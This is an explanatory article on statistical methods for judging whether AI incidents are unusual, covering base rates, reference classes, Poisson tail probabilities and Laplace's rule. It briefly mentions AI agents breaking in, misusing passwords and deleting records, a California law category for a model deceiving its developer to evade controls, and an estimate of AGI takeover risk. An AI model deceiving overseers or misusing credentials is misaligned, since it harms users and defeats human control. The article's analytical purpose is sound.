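# How unusual is an AI incident? Base rates, comparison sets and selection effects

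## What does it mean to call an AI incident anomalous?

An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an artificial intelligence system harms someone or something, or comes close to doing so. For example, a self-driving car hits a cyclist, a chatbot encourages a user to hurt himself, or a software agent deletes a company's records. Two public collections are widely used. Editors compile the AI Incident Database from reports that contributors submit, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically extracts cases from the news. Counts in both collections have been rising, and in 2026 AI companies disclosed a series of break-ins by AI agents, so people often ask whether something unusual is happening.

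To call an incident anomalous is to compare it with a set of past cases, called the comparison set (philosophers call it the reference class). The base rate is how often events of that kind occur in the comparison set, per unit of time or use. Anyone who calls a crash or a data leak unusual has some base rate in mind, though they usually don't state it.

### Incidents, near misses and jumps

Official and academic definitions disagree about whether harm must have occurred. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) requires it. It defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have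 led to such harm, including a near miss, is a "hazard". The EU AI Act is similar. Under *Article 73*, companies must report "serious incidents", which are defined by outcomes that have already occurred, starting with a death or serious harm to health (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025).

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" in the broader sense common in safety science, which covers harmful events and near misses. Wei and Heim add that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database also includes "near harm".

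California's law on frontier AI, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), mixes the two approaches. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require injury, death or other harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no harm results, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment to the bill that narrowed certain categories to events that actually result in harm.

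A near miss is ordinarily an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) also requires that something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event counts as a near miss. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not count, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. The OECD would probably classify both events as hazards.

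These choices change the counts considerably. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when it was written, so counting both gives a total 58% larger than counting incidents alone. An early classification of 100 cases at the AI Incident Database found harm in 41, a near miss in 15, and 44 in which the coders could not tell. The number of harmful events could therefore be anywhere from 41 to 85. Researchers who want to count only real harms have to sort the reports themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) screened each OECD report for whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed to it.

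Anomalies in AI also include capability jumps, which are improvements in measured performance larger than the earlier trend predicted. Suppose successive models have gained about ten points a year on some test, and most land within two points of the trend line. A model that appears six months after the last one should gain about five points. A twelve-point gain would be a jump, while a six-point gain would be roughly on trend, even if it set a record. The arithmetic below is for counts of events, so it does not apply directly to test scores, but the reasoning about evidence does.

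### Three factors behind a count

A count of incidents is misleading without a measure of exposure, the number of opportunities for an incident to happen. In air travel, that measure can be passenger miles. According to the AI Incident Database, which takes aviation as its model, fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. For AI, exposure might be measured in miles driven, conversations held or test runs made, and the choice of unit changes the rate. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that a hospital could count every output of an AI system, every clinical decision that an output informed, or every patient encounter in which a system was active. A single stay can trigger hundreds of outputs. If each stay involves 300 outputs and one stay in a thousand ends in an AI-related injury, the injury rate is one per 1,000 stays or one per 300,000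 outputs.

Exposure and the rate of harm together determine how many incidents happen. How many of them anyone can count depends also on the recording probability, the chance that someone detects an event, reports it and enters it in the record. Put together:

**expected recorded count = exposure × rate per unit of exposure × recording probability**

Take an invented company whose AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, complete 800,000 tasks a year. One task in 10,000 causes an incident, which makes 80 incidents. One incident in 20 reaches a public database. The expected recorded count is 800,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/20 = 4. The following year the expected count is 8, and there are several ways to get there:

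| What changed | Tasks | Rate | Actual incidents | Recording probability | Expected recorded count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Use doubled | 1,600,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 5% | 8 |
| Agents fail twice as often | 800,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 160 | 5% | 8 |
| Recording doubled | 800,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Use quadrupled, agents fail half as often | 3,200,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 160 | 5% | 8 |

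In the last row, the recorded count has doubled even though the agents have become twice as safe per task. When recording doubles, no additional harm has occurred. Someone who has only the recorded counts cannot tell these cases apart, which is why Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure.

The recording probability is the least familiar of the three factors, and it can change a lot without anyone noticing. Mengesha and colleagues break it into six filters. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it must survive, that record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. The pass rates multiply, so if 60% of the events that reach each filter get through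 it, about 5% of all events end up in the database (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). Raising each pass rate to 67% increases that share to about 9%, which nearly doubles the count. Because the last filter is the definition itself, the disagreement over whether near misses count as incidents also affects the recording probability.

A database with a low recording probability can still support comparisons, provided that probability stays constant. If it records 5% of incidents in each of two years, its counts are far too low, but a doubling in the count still reflects a doubling in incidents, apart from chance. Comparisons become unreliable when the recording probability changes over time or differs between the kinds of event being compared.

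### How improbable was it?

Even with all three factors fixed, the count will vary. The company in the example expects four recorded incidents a year and will sometimes get two, or seven. The simplest model of this variation is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when there are a great many opportunities, each with a tiny chance of producing one, and no event makes another more or less likely. It needs only the expected number, written λ (lambda). The probability of exactly k events is

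P(exactly k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1).

The probability of exactly k events is a poor measure of whether k is unusually high. When the expected count λ is 100, the probability of exactly 100 events is only about 4%, even though no other count is more likely. In 1948 the mathematician Weaver proposed a surprise index that corrects for this by dividing the average probability of an outcome, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, by the probability of the outcome that occurred. *A surprising result about surprise index* (Cook, 2024) gives an approximation of about 1/(2√(πλ)) for this average in the Poisson case. The index for exactly 100 events when 100 are expected is therefore about 0.7, while outcomes that deserve surprise score well above 1.

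The usual remedy is to ask for the chance of a count at least as high as the one observed, known as the tail probability. One adds up the probabilities of all the smaller counts and subtracts the sum from 1:

P(at least k) = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + … + P(k − 1)]

Suppose the company expects four recorded incidents in a year and eight appear. With λ = 4, the probabilities of zero to seven incidents are 0.018, 0.073, 0.147, 0.195, 0.195, 0.156, 0.104 and 0.060. These sum to about 0.949, so the chance of eight or more is about 5%. If nothing changed for a century, about five years would have eight or more incidents, on average.

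The calculation is reliable only if incidents are independent. When thousands of customers run the same model, one flaw can cause many incidents at once, and the Poisson figure then understates how often high counts occur.

### Why rarity does not prove change

The 5% is the probability of a count this high if nothing had changed. It does not mean that something has changed with 95% probability. Estimating the probability of a change also requires knowing how likely the same count would be if something had changed, information the tail probability does not provide.

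The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours a change. It is the probability of the observation if there was a change, divided by its probability if there was none. Both probabilities are for the exact count, because the two hypotheses have to account for the same observation. If the expected count had doubled from four to eight, the probability of exactly eight incidents would be 0.140; at the old level it is 0.030. The observation therefore favours a doubling by a factor of about 4.7, which is much weaker evidence than the one-in-twenty chance of eight or more incidents at the old level might suggest. No other expected count would give a higher ratio, since eight incidents are most probable when the expected count is eight.

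How likely a doubling should seem after the observation depends on how likely it seemed before. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Someone who gave a doubling a 20% chance beforehand (odds of 1 to 4) should now give it about 54%. Someone who started at 5% should now be at about 20%, and should still think a doubling less likely than not.

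"Something changed" is also too vague to test. Suppose a commentator takes the eight incidents as a sign that the expected count has risen from four to forty. Eight incidents are about 43 million times more likely if the expected count is still four than if it is now forty. An observation that is improbable under the old expectation can therefore be strong evidence against a particular claim of change.

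Even a large likelihood ratio in favour of a doubled count does not show which factor doubled. Eight incidents are equally probable under more use, worse agents or better recording, so the likelihood ratio between any two of these explanations is exactly 1. Choosing among them requires separate evidence, such as usage figures or a record of when monitoring improved.

Philosophers writing about surprise have also argued that improbability is not enough to make an event surprising. Paul Horwich compared a person who wins a lottery with a billion entrants to a person who wins three lotteries with a thousand entrants each. If the draws are fair, each feat has a probability of one in a billion, yet only the triple win makes people suspect cheating. One explanation is that somebody was bound to win the big lottery, whereas if the same thousand people enter all three small ones, the chance that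 anyone wins all three is one in a million. *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) summarises his condition as requiring that a surprising event be improbable, but more probable on some alternative assumption that is not itself extremely improbable. The paper disputes that this captures everything people mean by surprise, but agrees that improbability is not enough. *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, by Maguire, Moser and colleagues, gives a similar psychological account, in which surprising observations undermine the model a person was using and imply another cause.

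### Two ways to get it wrong

These calculations all start from an expected count, and if that count is wrong, the results will be too. One source of error is the choice of comparison set. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has three collisions in a month. It averaged one a month over the previous year, and at that rate the chance of three or more is about 8%, which is at least worth a look. Human drivers covering the same distance on the same streets would have had four collisions on average. At that rate the chance of three or more is 76%, and the month looks ordinary. Both calculations are correct, but the first helps determine whether the fleet has got worse, and the second whether it is more dangerous than the human drivers it replaces. Someone who uses the wrong comparison set for their question will be confident in a wrong answer.

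The other source of error is selection. A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when something related to what we want to measure affects which cases we see. Suppose a company's AI agent misuses a password about once every four months and nobody notices. One day an engineer catches a case. The company then does a look-back search, which means checking its old logs for earlier cases. It finds five more from the past two years and announces all six in one month. Counted by when they happened, six cases in 24 months match the expected rate. But an outsider who counts by disclosure date sees six cases in a month when the expected number was 0.25. The Poisson formula gives that a probability of less than one in three million, even though the agent's behavior never changed.

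## How does the choice of comparison set change the verdict?

Three collisions in a month looked worrying compared with the robotaxi fleet's own past but ordinary compared with human drivers. The collisions themselves don't determine which comparison to make. Any event belongs to many classes, and events of its kind are more frequent in some than in others. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which class to use the reference class problem.

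The logician John Venn described the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). In one of his examples, with invented figures, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is English and has consumption. Both statistics can be true, but he cannot tell from them whether to go. The problem is especially awkward for philosophers such as Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are long-run frequencies. On this view, a single event has no probability until someone assigns it to a class, because a frequency exists only within a class.

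Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other theories of probability also face the reference class problem. Someone who thinks of probability as a physical tendency must still say what kind of setup has the tendency, and someone who thinks of it as the support that evidence gives a claim must say which evidence. A subjectivist who permits any consistent set of beliefs avoids the problem, but only because the theory then gives no guidance about what to believe. Hájek's partial solution is to make every probability conditional. There is a probability of three collisions given the fleet's past rate and another given the human rate, but no further fact about "the" probability. He concedes that anyone who has to act must still choose which probability to use.

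### Rules for choosing

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works well when each class contains the next narrower one. If there are good data on robotaxis, on robotaxis at night, and on robotaxis at night in the rain, a collision on a rainy night should be judged by the rainy-night figures. The advice does not help with John Smith, because there are no figures for English people with consumption, and the two available classes overlap without either containing the other.

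Each detail added to the comparison class makes it more similar to the case at hand, but also makes its rate less reliable because fewer events remain. The random error in a count of independent events is roughly the square root of the count, so a rate based on 400 collisions is uncertain by about 5%, and one based on four collisions by about 50%. With enough detail, the class contains only the event itself, and the frequency is 100%.

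Another option is to pool several classes. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* does this to estimate the risk that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any mental task, causes human extinction by 2070. The classes include newly dominant species, earlier inventions, known extinction threats and defective products. The estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. Even the type of average matters. The estimates for the share of species that die out when a much more intelligent species appears have a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69%, about 13 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.524%.

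Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps proposing a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that a list at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. In this case, the worry about AI grows with the weight given to what humans did to other animals. That seems a fair defence of making the list, though it doesn't justify any particular weights.

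An analyst can also choose a comparison set by causal relevance, keeping the features that affect the chance of the event and ignoring the rest. A robotaxi's comparison set would take account of rain, for example, but not the colour of the car's paint. The analyst therefore needs to know what causes collisions. Engineers often know this for familiar machines, but the causes of a new kind of AI failure may be what investigators are trying to find out, and they may have only a handful of cases to work with.

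*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that when someone makes a large number of individual predictions at once, statistical methods can keep the reference class problem small, although they cannot solve it for any one case. For example, an insurer with a million policies can check its predictions against what happened in many overlapping groups and correct the ones that fail. A person judging one strange month has much less to check against.

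### Forty incidents in a month

Counts from the AI Incident Database, published in Stanford University's annual AI Index report, can serve as an example. The 2026 edition gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. Suppose the database then records 40 incidents in a single month.

Incidents averaged 30.2 a month in 2025. If they are independent and the rate has not changed, the Poisson formula gives a 4.9% chance (about 1 in 20) of 40 or more in a month, so such a month would be busy but not very surprising. At the 2024 average of 19.4 a month, the chance is about 1 in 35,000.

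The AI Index charts incidents back to 2012. If we assume that the twelve years before 2024 averaged 50 incidents each, the fourteen years from 2012 to 2025 would hold 1,195 incidents, or 7.1 a month, and the chance of 40 or more in a month would be about 1 in 70 quadrillion. This figure depends heavily on the assumed average. With an earlier average of 100 a year, the chance would be about 1 in 190 billion, but no plausible average makes the month look normal.

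A probability so small that the event would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe is mostly evidence that the calculation used a false assumption. Here, the calculation assumed that incidents had arrived at a constant rate since 2012, which the 2025 total had already ruled out. AI incidents are more common in the record than they were a decade ago, and this was clear without the 40-incident month. The 1 in 20 probability is the relevant one for judging whether that month departs from recent experience.

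Independence is doubtful too. Suppose that flaws turn up at random and each one causes four recorded incidents in the same month. The average count stays the same, but its variance, the usual measure of spread, is four times as large as the Poisson formula assumes. A month with 40 incidents now needs only ten flaws, and the formula applies to the flaws:

| Comparison set | Expected incidents a month | Chance of 40 or more, independent | Chance of 40 or more, in groups of four |
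|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30.2 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 |
| 2024 | 19.4 | 1 in 35,000 | 1 in 37 |
| 2012 to 2025 (earlier years assumed) | 7.1 | 1 in 70 quadrillion | 1 in 57,000 |

Allowing for clustering makes the month less surprising against every comparison set, most of all where the figure calculated by assuming independent incidents was most extreme. The order of the three verdicts does not change.

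The groups of four are hypothetical, but an analyst could estimate the real amount of clustering from how much past monthly counts varied. The analyst would first have to remove the upward trend, because that trend alone makes the counts vary a great deal over the whole record. An analyst who treated all of that variation as clustering would find almost no month unusual.

The comparison set must also come from the same source as the event. Help Net Security reports that the OECD's monitor reached 435 incidents in one month at the start of 2026. That is more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. A month with 40 incidents in the AI Incident Database would therefore look unusually quiet if compared with the OECD's figures.

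### Long windows and short ones

Comparing the present with the whole historical record almost always makes it look unusual if counts have been rising, and can hide a real deterioration if they have been falling. For example, aviation fatalities per passenger mile have fallen so far since 1970 that a year several times worse than last year could still be better than the historical average.

Suppose that some type of accident happened 20 times a year in one decade and five times a year in the next. An airline regulator who used the average over both decades, 12.5 a year, would see a year with ten accidents as slightly better than normal and find nothing to investigate. The chance of at least ten accidents in a year is 80% at that average, but 3% at the recent rate of five.

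A short window, however, gives a noisier estimate. Suppose the rise in AI incidents between 2024 and 2025 was steady, with the monthly rate increasing by about 0.9 each month and reaching 35.5 by the end of 2025. An analyst could estimate that final rate by averaging the last month, the last year or the whole record. Each average will be off because it includes older months, when the rate was lower, and because monthly counts vary by chance. Squaring these two errors, adding them and taking the square root gives a typical overall error.

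| Window ending December 2025 | Error from old data | Random error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 4 months | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 12 months | 5.4 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 168 months | 28.4 | 0.2 | 28.4 |

The whole-record average is extremely precise and badly wrong. A single month is about as bad as a full year, for opposite reasons, and four months do better than either. In general, if the current rate is λ and it rises by g each month, a window of T months has a squared error of about λ/T + (gT/2)². That is smallest when

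T³ = 2λ/g²

which here gives about four and a half months. If incidents arrive in groups of four, there is more noise to average out and the best window is about seven months. If the rate isn't changing at all, then g is zero and the longest window is best. The catch is that one needs to know g to use the formula, and estimating a trend takes a longer window than estimating a level.

Even an up-to-date rate doesn't settle what to expect next. The count grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If it grew by 55% again, 2026 would average about 47 incidents a month, and the chance of 40 or more in a given month would be 86%. A month with 40 incidents, which looked like a 1-in-35,000 event against the 2024 rate, would then be slightly below average. This comparison set is weak because it projects a third yearly total from only two. But using the 2025 rate unchanged is also a forecast, since it assumes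 no growth. The same difficulty arises when choosing a time window for capability trends.

Recency weighting avoids a sharp cut-off by counting older data for less, though the analyst still has to choose how quickly the weights fall. If each month gets 80% of the weight of the month after it, a month five months back counts about a third as much as the latest one. This reduces noise about as well as a plain nine-month average, and the data are equally old on average. But with recency weighting a bad month fades out gradually, whereas it drops out of a nine-month average all at once, making the estimate jump even if nothing has changed recently.

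Partial pooling is a compromise between a narrow class and a broad one. Suppose that a new model causes three incidents in its first 50,000 tasks, a rate of 6 per 100,000, while earlier models averaged 2 per 100,000. The earlier models differ enough from one another that the analyst gives their average only as much weight as 100,000 tasks of direct experience. Adding two incidents in 100,000 tasks to the new model's record gives five in 150,000, or 3.3 per 100,000. If the new model keeps failing at the same rate and reaches 30 incidents in 500,000 tasks, the estimate rises to 5.3 and the earlier models hardly affect it.

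Partial pooling is usually more accurate than using either class alone, provided that the new model is similar to the old ones. If it differs in an important way, partial pooling will make it look safer than it is during the first weeks, when a warning would be most useful.

### When there are hardly any events

Everything so far has relied on a record with many events. But some of the events people most want to judge have happened once or not at all, and for those events a simple frequency gives absurd answers. If an event hasn't happened in ten years, for example, its frequency is zero, which would imply that it can never happen.

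Laplace's rule of succession is the traditional way around this. If an event has occurred in S of T trials, the rule puts the probability that it occurs in the next trial at

(S + 1) / (T + 2)

The rule follows from treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before seeing any data. It amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one in which the event occurred and one in which it did not.

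Unlike a series of coin tosses, a period of time has no obvious division into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* that the choice of trial length changes the answer. In their example, a region has had no earthquake for a decade. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gets a 2/3 chance of no earthquake in the next decade. A colleague who treats it as ten one-year trials multiplies 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 and gets 11/21, or 52%. Their estimates differ because they in effect started with different beliefs. Before any data, Laplace's rule gives a quake-free decade a probability of 1/2 if a trial is a decade, but only 1/11 if a trial is a year.

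Sevilla and Erdil remove the trials altogether. They assume that events follow a Poisson process with an unknown rate λ, and they look for a starting belief about λ that stays the same whether one measures time in years or days. Only one qualifies, a weight proportional to 1/λ. It cannot handle a record with no events, because it then implies that there will never be one, so they add a single imaginary event. After S real events in a period of length T, the weight on each possible rate is proportional to λ^S × e^(−λT). The chance of no event in a further period t at a known rate is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the weights gives

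P(no event in the next t) = (1 + t/T)^−(S + 1)

For the earthquake region, S is 0 and both periods are ten years, so the answer is 1/2 whether the seismologists count in years, months or seconds.

This formula assumes that the analyst fixed the start of the period without looking at the events. But the record often begins with the first known case, because nobody was keeping track before then. Such a period is certain to contain at least one event, so that event gives no information about how frequent events are. Sevilla and Erdil therefore subtract it, which makes the exponent −S.

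The difference is largest when events are few. Suppose the first known incident of some kind happened two months ago and none has followed. The uncorrected formula puts the chance of another within the next two months at 75%, and the corrected one at 50%. The gap shrinks with more history. Sevilla and Erdil mention three pandemics that killed more than 3% of the world's population, beginning with the Antonine Plague in the second century. If we take the period as 1,850 years, the uncorrected formula gives a 19% chance of another in the next century, and the corrected one gives 15%.

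The paper's worked example does not quite follow the recommendation in its summary table, which is to include an imaginary event. Chile had earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in 2010, 2014 and 2015, and the paper calculates a 37.8% chance of no further one in the 7.5 years to 2030. That calculation drops the first earthquake but omits the imaginary event. Including it lowers the chance to 23%, almost the same as the 24% that the ordinary Laplace's rule gives with monthly trials. When the paper extends the record to 14 earthquakes since 1906, the chance is 44% without the imaginary event and 42% with it. The imaginary event therefore has much more influence when the record contains only three earthquakes.

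Neither version uses any knowledge about the event, which *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* criticizes for two reasons. Laplace's rule gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance of happening in the first trial, so it usually overstates the chance of such events, and it ignores improvements in technology over time. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their own formula also overstates the chance of unprecedented events, and it performs worst when the record is still short and there is reason to expect a long wait.

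### When did the clock start?

The most detailed study of this effect concerns the arrival of AGI. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates how likely AGI by 2036 should have seemed to someone who knew only how much effort had gone into AI research and that it had not yet succeeded. The paper deliberately ignores how capable AI systems already were, so it is useful here for showing how its estimates change with the comparison set.

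Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if each year counts as one trial and the trials start in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. Starting in 1800 lowers the chance to 7%, because it adds more years without AGI. Starting in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable, raises it to 43%.

Davidson considered these figures untrustworthy because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. By that reasoning the Dartmouth researchers should have expected AGI within ten years with 91% probability. He therefore replaced the 50% with lower values, based on comparisons with other ambitious technologies and with mathematical conjectures. The start date then matters less, and how much less depends on the value chosen:

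| Start date | First-year chance 1 in 50 | First-year chance 1 in 100 | First-year chance 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Someone who already thought AGI would be very hard to build learns little from a few more decades of failure, so the figures in the right-hand column barely change until the start date goes back to antiquity.

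Starting in 5000 BC can be defended, though it sounds silly, because people have always tried to automate their work. Davidson kept the ancient years but gave them less weight, in proportion to the population, economic growth or technological progress of the time. This is recency weighting with a causal justification, because a year in the Bronze Age offered far fewer opportunities to invent AGI than a year in the 1990s. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the weighting raises the 0.22% to between 4.0% and 5.0%, depending on which measure sets the weights.

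Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the report, concludes that alternative start dates make no significant difference once the weighting is in place. That is a little generous, because a fall from 8.9% to between 4% and 5% is still roughly a halving. But this is much smaller than the earlier fortyfold difference, and the improvement came from asking what the passing years were supposed to measure.

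### Running every defensible comparison

An analyst who cannot justify a single comparison set can run all the reasonable ones and publish the range of results. Psychologists have a formal version of this. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) addresses the many decisions researchers must make about how to analyse their data, some of them arbitrary. Research on birth order is a well-known example. The Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility* describes one study that found an effect only when "firstborn" meant the first child of that sex, and another that found one only among anxious people.

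Simonsohn and colleagues propose listing every specification (a complete set of analytical choices) that is theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. Researchers then plot the results side by side and run a test across the whole set. They can also commit to the list before they see the data. An ordinary advance plan commits them to one valid analysis when another might have given the opposite answer. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that the full set shows which choices the conclusion depends on.

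The 40-incident month can be tested this way against five comparison sets: 2024, 2025, the two years together, the whole record, and 2025 with growth continuing at 55%. Each set can be run with independent incidents and with incidents in groups of four, which makes ten specifications. With the two years together, the chance of 40 or more incidents is 0.3% if incidents are independent and 10% if they come in groups of four. With continued growth, the figures are 86% and 73%. Across all ten specifications, the chance ranges from 86% down to 1 in 70 quadrillion. It is below 5% in six of them, and below 1% in four of those six.

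The estimates vary too widely to give a verdict, but all four specifications with an expected incident count at least as high as 2025's give a chance of about 5% or higher. People who disagree about the month are therefore mostly disagreeing about whether the levels of 2024 and earlier are still relevant, which they can argue about directly.

It is hard to decide which choices are "defensible". Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that methods of this kind treat the alternatives as arbitrary or equally reasonable, with little guidance on how to tell whether they are. If one choice is actually better than another, including both mixes good answers with bad ones. For example, the whole-record set relies on a constant rate, which is false, so there is a strong argument for removing it. The lowest probability then becomes 1 in 35,000. Someone who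 wanted the month to look alarming could instead add windows starting in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Each would give a tiny probability and raise the share of specifications in which the month looks unusual. The rule against redundancy is supposed to prevent this, but someone still has to decide what counts as redundant.

All ten specifications compare raw counts without adjusting for exposure or for the probability that an incident is recorded. They could all be wrong for the same reason, so even ten matching verdicts would not show that AI systems had become more likely to fail.

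## How surprising is a cluster, a first or a record?

The law of truly large numbers is that "with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen." The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller gave it that name in a 1989 paper, which Singal (2004) quotes in *Coincidences*. If some coincidence happens to one person in a million each day, a country of 250 million people will have 250 of them a day and close to 100,000 a year. Likewise, if a chatbot holds a billion conversations a day and one in a million goes wrong in a bizarre way, there will be 1,000 bizarre failures a day, and some users will post screenshots.

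Diaconis and Mosteller discuss a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice. The New York Times put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which is the correct chance that a particular person who buys one ticket in each of exactly two lotteries will win both. But nobody had picked this woman out before she won. Two statisticians at Purdue University calculated that the chance of somebody in the United States winning a lottery twice was better than even over seven years, and better than 1 in 30 over the four months between her two wins.

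The error behind the 1-in-17-trillion figure is often called the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the tightest group of holes. *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013) gives a milder case. The chance that a hand of 13 cards contains all four queens is 0.26%. But a player who notices the queens only after looking at the hand would have been just as struck by four kings or four sevens, and the chance of holding all four cards of at least one rank is about 3.4%.

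If an event has probability p in each of m independent places, and an analyst would have picked it out wherever it turned up, the relevant probability is

1 − (1 − p)^m

One month had 40 recorded AI incidents. At the 2025 rate, a month chosen beforehand had a 4.9% chance of 40 or more. The chance of finding at least one such month in a year is 45%, and that is the relevant figure for someone who looks through all 12 months and picks the busiest. Sorting incidents by type increases the number of counts to look through. With 20 types and 12 months there are 240 monthly counts, and the chance that at least one of them reaches a level with a 1-in-100 probability is 91%.

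### Three crashes in eight days

In July 2014 three airliners crashed within eight days, in Ukraine, Taiwan and Mali. The statistician David Spiegelhalter calculated how surprising this was in *Another tragic cluster* (2014), on the website Understanding Uncertainty. Over the previous ten years, 91 commercial flights with at least 18 passengers had crashed, so the expected number in any particular eight-day window was

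λ = 8 × 91 / 3,650 ≈ 0.199

The Poisson formula then gives the chance of three or more crashes as

1 − e^(−0.199) × (1 + 0.199 + 0.199²/2) ≈ 0.00114

which is about 1 in 880. Spiegelhalter rounds it to 1 in 1,000. Again, this is the probability for a person who had named those eight days in advance. Ten years contain 456 separate eight-day windows, and the chance that at least one of them has three or more crashes is 41%.

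Separate windows miss any cluster that straddles two of them. The scan statistic avoids this. *Peak finding through Scan Statistics* defines it as the largest number of events in any window of a given length, wherever the window starts. Using a scan-statistic adjustment, Spiegelhalter put the chance of at least three crashes in some eight-day window at 59%.

That figure is probably too low. A crash starts a cluster if at least two more follow within eight days. For any one crash the chance of this is 1 − e^(−0.199) × (1 + 0.199), or about 1.7%, so 91 crashes should start about 1.6 clusters a decade. If the clusters were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 80%. The true figure is slightly lower because clusters can overlap. An approximation by the statistician Alm, which *Peak finding through Scan Statistics* also uses, gives 75%. A reader of Spiegelhalter's article ran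 10,000 simulations, each scattering 91 crashes at random over ten years, and found a cluster in 76% of them.

Even the 75% figure depends on the assumption that eight days was the natural length to check. *Analysis of cosmic ray data* notes that its treatment of the scan statistic requires a window length specified in advance, whereas the eight-day window in 2014 came from the crashes themselves. Newspapers would presumably also have reported two crashes in one day or six in a month.

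One of the three planes belonged to Malaysia Airlines, which had lost another that March. A reader asked the statistician Thomas Lumley whether two disasters at one airline within six months were rare. In a comment on *Air flight crash risk* (2014), Lumley answered that many pairs of crashes happen within six months of each other, and that with about 250 airlines, each pair has roughly a 1-in-250 chance of involving the same one. With 91 crashes in ten years, there should be about 400 such pairs. About 1.6 of them would be expected to involve the same airline, and the chance of at least one is about 80%. This is a rough figure because airlines differ in size and safety.

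Lumley wasn't worried about the three crashes, mainly because two were different types of accident and the third plane was deliberately shot down. He contrasted them with the fires on the first Boeing Dreamliners, which were related. A shared cause can make a cluster important even when the number of incidents is unremarkable. Three failures of one AI model in a week might be well within the normal range and still come from a single flaw that its developer should fix.

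### The worst so far

A record is a case more extreme than every earlier one. Suppose that the severities of AI incidents all come from one unchanged distribution. Then each of N incidents is equally likely to be the worst, and the chance that the worst one is among the latest n is

n / N

The formula works for any distribution of severities, as long as there are no ties. *Extremes and Records* (2019) derives the case where n is 1.

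The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents on October 13, 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). By September 21, 2026, its identifiers had reached 1,697. If each identifier stands for one incident, the latest 497 were added in a little over eleven months and make up 29% of the total. Even with no change in the typical severity of AI incidents, there was therefore about a 3-in-10 chance that the worst incident in the database would be among them.

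The calculation requires a single ranking of severity, which is hard to produce when one incident is a death and another is a large fraud. It also requires that editors have not become more or less inclined to record severe cases. Also, "latest" means most recently recorded, and the newest entries in September 2026 included a police stalking case that a Kansas television station had covered in 2022 and a knife attack from October 2024.

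Commentators can choose which kind of severity to report. An incident might set a record for deaths, money lost, people affected, duration or the number of systems involved. If these five measures were independent, there would be an 82% chance that the latest 497 incidents included at least one of the five records.

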